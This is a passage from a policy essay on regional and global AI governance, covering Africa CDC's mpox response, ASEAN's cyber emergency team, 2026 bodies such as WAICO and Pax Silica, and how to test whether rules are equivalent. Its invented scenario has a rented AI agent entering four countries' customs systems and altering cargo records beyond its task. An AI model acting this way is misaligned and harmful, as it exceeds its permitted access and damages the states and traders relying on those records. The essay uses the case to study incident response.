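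Director-General Jean Kaseya first used this authority on 13 August 2024, for mpox, a viral disease. African countries had reported more than 17,000 suspected cases and over 500 deaths that year, most of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The WHO declared a global emergency the next day, but it had already called its expert committee together, so the African declaration probably did not speed up the global one.

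Kaseya's declaration could not force a government to pay or a manufacturer to deliver. The African Union had approved $10.4 million for the response, less than 2% of the almost $600 million needed for the six-month plan that Africa CDC and the WHO published in September. Donors had to supply most of the rest, and the United States alone promised $500 million and a million vaccine doses.

Vaccines also came slowly. Africa CDC estimated that the continent needed ten million doses. Congo's first delivery, of about 99,000 doses, arrived 23 days after the declaration, and vaccination there began a month later. In November a joint allocation scheme assigned 899,000 doses to nine countries, with about 85% going to Congo.

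Africa CDC and the WHO coordinated better than one might expect of two bodies with overlapping mandates. They agreed on a single plan and budget and ran a joint incident team, so a health ministry did not have to satisfy two sets of advisers. But they sometimes judged the danger differently, and Africa CDC kept its emergency in place when the WHO ended its own in September 2025.

The declaration's effect is hard to separate from that of the global emergency declaration that followed within a day. But Africa CDC could act without waiting for 55 governments to agree that there was an emergency, whereas a body that works by consensus would have had to wait.

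### ASEAN's computer emergency response team

A computer emergency response team is probably the regional body best placed to handle an AI agent that enters other people's systems. Many countries have a national team that helps organisations deal with cyber attacks, and ASEAN's regional team links the national teams of its member states.

The ASEAN regional team's eight functions include passing information between the national teams, keeping a network of contacts, running exercises and training, and working with companies and universities. None of them gives it the power to investigate an attack or instruct a national team. A draft of ASEAN's cybersecurity strategy for 2021 to 2025 required that the regional team not "take over or impinge on" the national teams' role.

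The team is also small. Singapore hosts it and is paying $10.1 million over ten years to fund it, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity* (2024). At the $100,000 per employee assumed in earlier examples, about $1 million a year would employ ten people and leave almost nothing else. But the funding also had to cover joint training, exercises and threat data bought from companies, according to the agency's *Singapore Moves Ahead to Establish the ASEAN Regional CERT* (2024). Member states take turns providing the coordinator who leads the task force that guides the team.

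Even this modest body took nine years to set up. A 2015 ASEAN plan called for a feasibility study, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Establishment of ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT)* (2022), and members agreed on the eight functions in 2019. They settled the funding in February 2024, and the team's premises opened that October.

The information channel began work in May 2025. That October, 36 incident responders first used it in a drill, as the agency reported in *CERTs From ASEAN Member States Gather In Singapore For The First Time* (2025). They came from the ten countries then in ASEAN, Timor-Leste and five partner countries, and they also practised handling a simulated incident affecting critical systems in several countries. A drill can show that the channel works, but not whether a government would use it to admit a real and embarrassing failure.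 In October 2026 ministers welcomed a new strategy that would strengthen the team's operations, according to the Indonesian report *Kejahatan Siber Kian Kompleks dan Lintas Negara, BSSN Dorong Penguatan Ketahanan* (2026).

### What the centres had ready in advance

All three centres depended on arrangements that governments had made before the emergency:

| | AHA Centre | Africa CDC | ASEAN cyber team |
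|---|---|---|---|
| **Procedure** | Forms and rules for requests, offers and consent | A rule on who may declare an emergency | An operating framework and yearly drills |
| **Contact in each state** | Disaster agencies | Health ministries and public health institutes | National response teams |
| **Trusted data** | Hazard monitoring, assessors on the ground | Case reports and laboratory tests | Threat reports that members choose to share |
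| **Money in advance** | Core budget and relief stockpile | A small sum from the African Union | Up to ten years of funding from Singapore |

The contacts would be the cheapest part for an AI centre to copy. Each state would need two named people and a phone that somebody answers at night, and the centre could check them with an unannounced call every month. A few hundred thousand dollars, approved in advance, would be enough for the centre to hire outside investigators on the first day of an incident without asking eleven finance ministries for permission.

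Getting data would be the hardest part, because the best record of what an AI agent did, and why, is usually on the developer's computers. By contrast, a seismologist in any country can measure an earthquake, and a laboratory can test for mpox without help from the people who spread it.

### An invented incident in four countries

Suppose countries A, B, C and D share a regional cyber team like ASEAN's. A freight company in A rents an AI agent from a developer on another continent to fill in customs forms. While looking for a missing code, the agent gets into the customs systems of all four countries and changes some cargo records. On Monday morning, a customs officer in A notices that the papers for one shipment no longer match the cargo.

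The first step is purely national. A's law requires the customs office to report to the cybersecurity agency, and it does so that day.

Telling the neighbours is voluntary, so the agency asks its minister. The minister worries that A will look careless, and the report does not reach the regional team until Thursday. The team's mandate allows it to circulate warnings, and it sends one within the hour. It has no right to inspect any country's systems, so each national agency must check its own. B finds altered records on Friday. C's contact changed jobs in the spring, so nobody there reads the message until the following Monday. D's agency reads it but does not reply, because D treats its customs systems as a state secret.

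By Saturday, A and B have traced the changes to the freight company's account. The regional team asks the developer to block the account and hand over the agent's logs, which record its instructions and actions. The developer blocks the account on Sunday, because its terms of service allow this and it doesn't want the agent to do more damage. It refuses to hand over the logs, citing its customer's confidentiality. A's prosecutors can ask the courts of the developer's home country for the logs, which may take months.

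The four customs systems also exchange data, so false records could spread from one to another. Only the customs authorities can cut the links. A wants to cut them immediately, but B fears queues of lorries at the border. The regional team proposes that both disconnect on Tuesday night, and they accept.

Importers now need to check their own records, so the public has to be told. The team can issue a joint notice only by consensus, but C asks for more time and D objects to any notice. A therefore publishes its own on Thursday, ten days after the first report, and importers in D read about it in the foreign press.

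Much of this delay was avoidable without giving the team any power over governments. The four states could have agreed beforehand that their agencies may share technical details without asking a minister. They could have named a second contact in each country and one at each large developer. They could also have let the team publish warnings that name no country. The invented timings below compare the two cases, with Monday as day 0:

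| Step | Who acts, and under what authority | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First report** | Customs office in A, under national law | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| **Report to the regional team** | A's cybersecurity agency, voluntarily | Day 3 | Day 0 |
| **Warning to the neighbours** | Regional team, under its mandate to share information | Day 3 | Day 0 |
| **Checks in B, C and D** | National agencies, under national law | Days 4 and 7, no reply from D | Day 1, no reply from D |
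| **Block on the account** | Developer, under its terms of service | Day 6 | Day 2 |
| **Cutting the data links** | Customs authorities, under national law | Day 8 | Day 2 |
| **Handover of the logs** | Developer by choice, or a court in its home country | Not within weeks | Not within weeks |
| **Public notice** | A alone, or the regional team with members' consent | Day 10 | Day 3 |

Governments have a good reason to accept such rules before an incident, when none of them knows whether it will be the embarrassed state or the one waiting for a warning. After an incident, the embarrassed state knows which it is and can veto the rules.

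A fast warning may be wrong, and a false alarm could stop trade at four borders. An early warning may also reveal a weakness that other countries have not yet repaired, so the first message should go only to the national teams and state plainly how sure the sender is. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, drew a similar conclusion from the Medicare case, telling an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

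### What a regional centre could not do

Even in the prepared case, D does not reply and the developer keeps the logs to itself. The regional team cannot make a member check its systems or admit what it finds. The team can still tell D what to look for, and D may quietly repair the fault.

The logs matter more, because without them investigators may not learn whether the agent misread its instructions, whether a person misused it or whether it would do the same again. A regional centre cannot compel a foreign developer to hand over the logs, whereas the EU can demand documents and fine a company that refuses. The four governments could require the developer to supply logs under their own contracts with it, but in this case the customer was a private freight company. To cover such cases, they would need national laws that apply to any company selling agents in their markets, and they might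 struggle to enforce those laws against a firm with no local office.

Some governments are making their own arrangements. Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore in October 2026 that covers technical exchanges on incident response, though it gives Singapore no priority access to unreleased models. Australia is considering AI safety legislation for 2027, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Such steps could help a regional centre if the governments passed on what they learned, but an agreement with confidentiality terms might prevent them from doing so.

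A centre would also have done little about the first 54 days of the Medicare case. The WHO got round secretive governments by listening to doctors and journalists, and an AI centre could likewise accept reports from security researchers, customers and a developer's own staff. But outsiders can report only what they can see, and OpenAI's review involved sifting 50 petabytes of its own data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. No regional team has the data or the computers for that.

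ASEAN's cyber team is the natural choice to handle incidents like the customs case because it already has the contacts and the channel. It would be poorly suited to handling an incident in which a chatbot gave wrong drug doses in four countries' hospitals. That incident would involve no break-in, and the people who needed the warning would be in health ministries, which a cybersecurity contact list may not include.

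## Is one central body better than many overlapping ones?

A single organisation responsible for AI safety could have warned the hospitals as easily as the customs offices. It would keep one list of contacts and one reporting form, and a developer would know whom to call. Political scientists have long argued over whether one central body does better than several overlapping ones, mostly in trade and environmental policy.

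### The case for each

Supporters of a central body argue that overlapping ones are wasteful, since each needs its own staff, meetings and experts. Their strongest argument is that many weak bodies together have less power than one strong one, because a developer that dislikes a request from one of them can ignore it or take the matter to another. A central body would also see more of the evidence. If a model misled a bank's customers in one country and a hospital's patients in another, one office would have both reports and could notice the common cause.

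One argument for having several bodies is that governments may not agree to a single one. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Keohane and Victor argued that states' interests in climate policy differed too much to produce one comprehensive regime. They thought that a set of loosely linked institutions could let each one suit its own subject and members, and let governments revise one without renegotiating the others.

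Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) had been more cautious. Governments had negotiated the ownership of seeds and plant genes in separate bodies for farming, biodiversity, trade and patents. They could take a proposal to whichever body suited them, and even write a rule in one body that deliberately contradicted a rule in another, to force a change in the other rule.

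Elinor Ostrom's evidence for having several centres comes from American police departments. In the 1970s she and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at direct services such as patrols, while large ones were better at running crime laboratories. Departments in the same metropolitan area rarely duplicated each other's work. Ostrom used the word "polycentric" for a system with many independent decision-making centres. In 2010 she applied the idea to climate change, where governments at every level could start immediately and learn from one another's experiments.

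Those police departments worked under state laws and courts that could settle their disputes. A regime complex has no such authority above it, so Ostrom's results may not apply to international bodies. Her finding about scale transfers more easily. Fraud tests in Khmer are like patrols because both depend on local knowledge, while a secure laboratory for frontier models is like a crime laboratory.

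### Six criteria from the history of treaties

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) applied this debate to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and use the record of other treaties to judge its advantages and disadvantages.

A central body can have more political power than many overlapping ones. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No body has comparable authority over environmental treaties, which have sometimes contradicted each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace the chemicals it banned with hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the mistake.

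Some of the trade measures the WTO deterred might have helped the environment, which makes it a less reassuring example of a central body. Cihon and colleagues also acknowledge that its power may simply have reflected American support. Since 2019 the WTO has had no working appeal court, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges.

Efficiency is also a reason to prefer one central body. Separate bodies compete for the same few machine-learning experts, and small states and charities struggle to attend every meeting. Suppose each forum takes one official 15 working days a year, including preparation and travel. Six forums would take 90 days, about 10% of the AI officials' total working time in a ministry that has four of them, but only 0.4% in a ministry that has a hundred.

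One argument against a central body is that negotiations can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. A later round of talks, which began in 1986 and grew to 125 parties, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. The later talks also covered services, farming and intellectual property, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. Cihon and colleagues expect negotiations to be especially slow when a few states hold most of a technology and companies know more about it than governments do, and both are true of AI.

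A central body may also be fragile once it exists. Lobbyists have only one organisation to win over, and a public failure could discredit later proposals. A decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. That could still happen in AI if all the bodies relied on the same developers for information.

One organisation is easier for states to attend than ten, but strict rules keep states out, so a central body tends to have either many members or demanding duties. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept legal obligations light so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, though it later withdrew. The Council of Europe made a similar compromise in its AI convention. With separate agreements, a reluctant power can join some and refuse others.

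Forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to the body most likely to give it the result it wants, can do harm or good. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when a UN forum stalled, and obtained the treaty banning the mines. In an early AI case, Canada and France proposed an international panel on the technology in 2018, the United States blocked it in the G7, and the negotiations moved to the OECD.

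A central body gives states an obvious place to settle contradictions between policies, but separate bodies can also coordinate if their secretariats talk to each other and their members ask them to. The WTO grew out of an earlier agreement and many regional and bilateral trade treaties, though this took decades. Bodies that deal with different uses of AI can't ignore each other completely, because rules on computing power or data affect nearly all of those uses.

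Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, take steps to work together and fill gaps without being told to. Researchers could survey officials, map the links between organisations and use software to find contradictions in their documents.

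### When does overlap hinder states?

Panke and Stapel, in *Exploring overlapping regionalism* (2018), count two regional organisations as overlapping if they share both members and policy fields. The shared policy field matters because two bodies with the same members but different subjects have little to disagree about.

Overlap hinders a state most when two bodies make demands that it can't meet at the same time. Eswatini belongs to the Southern African Customs Union, whose members need a common tariff on imports from outside. It also belongs to the trade bloc COMESA, and it has needed special permission to remain there without granting the bloc's full tariff preferences. By contrast, two courses on AI fraud may waste an official's time, but the official can attend both.

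A state can also use its membership in one organisation to block that organisation's cooperation with another. Hofmann examines this in *The politics of overlapping organizations* (2019). Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to NATO, and Turkey belongs to NATO but not to the EU. Because of their dispute over the island, each has obstructed formal cooperation between the two organisations, although 23 countries belong to both. States that belong to both can act as brokers, but they can't always overcome a veto.

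Pratt found a more encouraging pattern in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes* (2018). He collected over 2,000 policy documents from organisations that deal with counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring, and recorded where one organisation accepted another's rules. Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to specialise in different parts of the subject. Deference also reflected power, so the division of work may suit strong states better than weak ones. It is also harder to establish whether officials acted on this deference than to find it in documents.

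### The global bodies of 2026

Since Cihon and colleagues wrote, governments have founded several global bodies and groupings on AI without choosing one to lead the rest.

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, neither of which can bind states or inspect companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss the subject. The Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

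The panel's obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, lists several doubts about copying it. The IPCC built on almost two decades of international assessments, whereas scientists agree much less about some AI risks. Climate researchers also have rich public data, but companies hold much of the data on AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has urged experts from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the UN panel. That would help with the data problem if the companies share more than they already publish.

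The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European organisations. WAICO's priorities are to train people in developing countries, match AI suppliers with users, and support the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions.

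Eight more countries signed within about two weeks, and by November there were 38 signatories. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia accepted the agreement through a government decree that took effect on 26 November. As far as these reports show, most of the others have only signed, so it is too early to judge what WAICO does.

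Analysts disagree about how much WAICO will matter. *Waico*, an opinion article in The Business Times, argues that it could, without any formal authority, shape how countries use AI, although no G7 or EU country was among its 29 founders. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links its appeal to China's cheap and capable open-weight models. A ministry that builds its services on such a model may find it convenient to adopt the standards that go with it. One contributor to a discussion by the think tank CEIAS calls China's bid for leadership in AI governance more aspirational than effective so far, and another doubts that setting norms is WAICO's main purpose.

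Pax Silica, led by the United States, focuses more on supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI than on safety. Its founding declaration of December 2025 is non-binding, according to Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). NIICE's *Pax Silica* summarises the initiative's aims as reducing excessive dependencies, protecting the materials and capabilities that AI needs, and helping aligned countries develop and use the technology. The article also describes a $250 million fund that still needed approval from Congress.

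In June 2026, 35 countries signed another declaration at a Pax Silica event (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). It commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). A government that took that commitment seriously might hesitate to require tests of new models.

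On 21 September 2026, 20 countries and the EU supported another call for more control, a declaration initiated by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. It also asks regional organisations to help coordinate standards and ways of reporting serious incidents, and companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

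This proposal comes close to the narrow, coherent mandate that Cihon and colleagues favoured. But neither the United States nor China signed, and verification would mean little without access to their developers. The two countries announced a separate AI dialogue later that month. They might eventually agree on something a wider institution could check, or use the dialogue as a reason not to join one.

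*International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and warns that states increasingly prefer to extend existing ones. WAICO shows that states can still found a new organisation, at least when its published priorities are mostly training and cooperation. The review also raises a middle option, in which a new institution coordinates the AI work of many existing organisations. Governments could then centralise a few tasks, such as a common register of serious incidents, and leave the rest to the existing organisations.

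### Are ASEAN's members shopping, hedging or dividing?

ASEAN's members have spread themselves across these groupings:

| | WAICO agreement | Pax Silica | Declaration of 21 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brunei** | Signed 31 July 2026 | – | – |
| **Cambodia** | Signed 16 July 2026 | – | – |
| **Indonesia** | Signed 16 July 2026 | – | – |
| **Laos** | Signed 16 July 2026 | – | – |
| **Malaysia** | Signed 16 July 2026 | – | – |
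| **Myanmar** | Signed 16 July 2026 | – | – |
| **Philippines** | – | Joined April 2026 | – |
| **Singapore** | – | Joined December 2025 | Signed |
| **Thailand** | – | – | – |
| **Timor-Leste** | – | – | – |
| **Vietnam** | Signed 31 July 2026 | – | – |

Official statements confirm most of the signatures. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names Indonesia and Laos, and *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (2026), from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, confirms Cambodia's signature. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reproduces an official notice that records the signatures of Brunei and Vietnam. For Malaysia and Myanmar, the evidence is SESEC's list and The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*.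 The Malaysian news agency Bernama lists the Philippines as the thirteenth country to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and Asia Society (2026) dates the signing to April.

Some of the blank cells may be out of date. The November reports do not name WAICO's thirty-eighth signatory. Counts of Pax Silica's participants range from the 21 that The National named in June to 25 in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

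Seven members have signed the WAICO agreement, two have joined Pax Silica and none has done both. This doesn't necessarily mean the members are divided, because the two groupings do mostly different work. Joining Pax Silica to attract a chip factory doesn't stop a government from sending officials to a WAICO course. Forum shopping is also a poor description for now, because it means choosing between venues for the same decision, and neither grouping rules on questions such as whether a medical chatbot is safe.

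Hedging means keeping good relations with rival powers so that a quarrel with one does less damage. Kazakhstan is the clearest example. It has joined Pax Silica, signed the WAICO agreement and supported the September declaration. Its AI minister said in The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) that countries now compete for talent, computing power, data and a chance to shape the rules. Kazakhstan also offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office.

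No ASEAN member has hedged that openly, but several hedge in other ways. Officials from all 11 countries, including Pax Silica's two ASEAN members, Singapore and the Philippines, attended a meeting on AI with China in Nanning on 17 September 2026, according to VietnamPlus (2026). At the meeting, Vietnam proposed joint research on safety testing and shared methods for assessing risk. All 11 also belong to ASEAN's safety network project and its partnership with Japan. Before Brunei and Vietnam signed, The Business Times attributed the members' choices to different development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partners.

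This could still turn into a division if the groupings' technical work diverges. WAICO plans to harmonise standards, and Singapore helps to lead the institutes' network, which has written its own guidance on evaluation. If Malaysia adopted WAICO's test format and Singapore kept the institutes' format, the ASEAN network would again have to choose between rival formats, with a powerful sponsor behind each. Kenya could act as a broker, since it belongs to the institutes' network and signed both the WAICO agreement and the September declaration. If Malaysian officials stopped accepting evaluation reports from Singapore, that would be an early sign of division.

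### Can different rules be equally safe?

Researchers at Cambridge see more promise in this variety. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) summarises their study of 327 policy documents and press releases that ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum issued between 2015 and 2024. It describes these organisations' approach as "pragmatic pluralism", in which regions reach equivalent safety and accountability by different means. The examples include safeguards for algorithms, datasets that better represent African populations, and schemes that let companies test products under supervision.

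Part of this argument is convincing. A rule that suits a large company with lawyers may be useless to a street trader, and most of Southeast Asia's workers have informal jobs. Regions can also cooperate where they already agree. The study found that all four organisations treated climate adaptation and education as priorities, though ASEAN and the African Union put more weight on controlling their own data than the other two did.

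But documents and press releases can show only what organisations intended or claimed, not that the outcomes were equivalent. The Bennett School credits Southeast Asian countries with mandatory safeguards on algorithms, for example, but ASEAN's own guides contain only advice. The measures also do different things. A representative dataset may make a medical model more accurate for African patients, while a supervised trial might reveal whether the model helps criminals, so neither can replace the other.

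Some arguments for regional rules have little to do with safety. Louisa Tomar, writing in the Diplomatic Courier, recommends regional governance partly because it can focus more on creating markets than on constraints. That may be good economic policy, but a region that follows it should not expect other regions to treat its rules as being as protective as their own.

The EU's courts have faced a similar question about personal data. The European Commission may let companies send data to a country whose protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Court of Justice struck down the Commission's arrangements for the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could use the data in ways that Europeans had little power to challenge. The privacy principles that companies had accepted did not make up for this.

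To prove that their AI rules are equivalent, two regions would have to agree, before anyone saw the results, on a particular harm to measure and how small a difference to tolerate. Suppose region A requires tests before hospitals may use a chatbot, while region B requires a nurse to check its advice. The regions agree to tolerate a difference of one percentage point in how often dangerous advice reaches patients. Reviewers then look at 1,000 cases from similar patients in each region and find that dangerous advice reached 2.0% of patients in A and 2.4% in B.

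With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.4-point gap runs from 0.9 points in B's favour to 1.7 points in A's. The reviewers have found no clear difference, but they can't call the two systems equivalent for this harm, because the true difference could be larger than the regions agreed to tolerate. With 10,000 cases in each region and the same rates, the interval would run from about zero to 0.8 points in A's favour, and they could reasonably call the systems equivalent.

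Regions would also need to count incidents the same way. If hospitals in region B had no duty to report failures, the region's official figures might look better only because failures went unreported. The reviewers should therefore examine a random sample of patient records instead of relying on reports.

Counting harm does not work for rare disasters, because two regions could go ten years without one and still have very different defences. Evaluators could instead plant known faults in a set of models and have both regions test them. If region A's evaluators caught nine out of ten models that gave dangerous help with cyber attacks, and region B's caught four, the two regions' rules would not be equivalent for that risk, even if neither region had yet suffered an attack.
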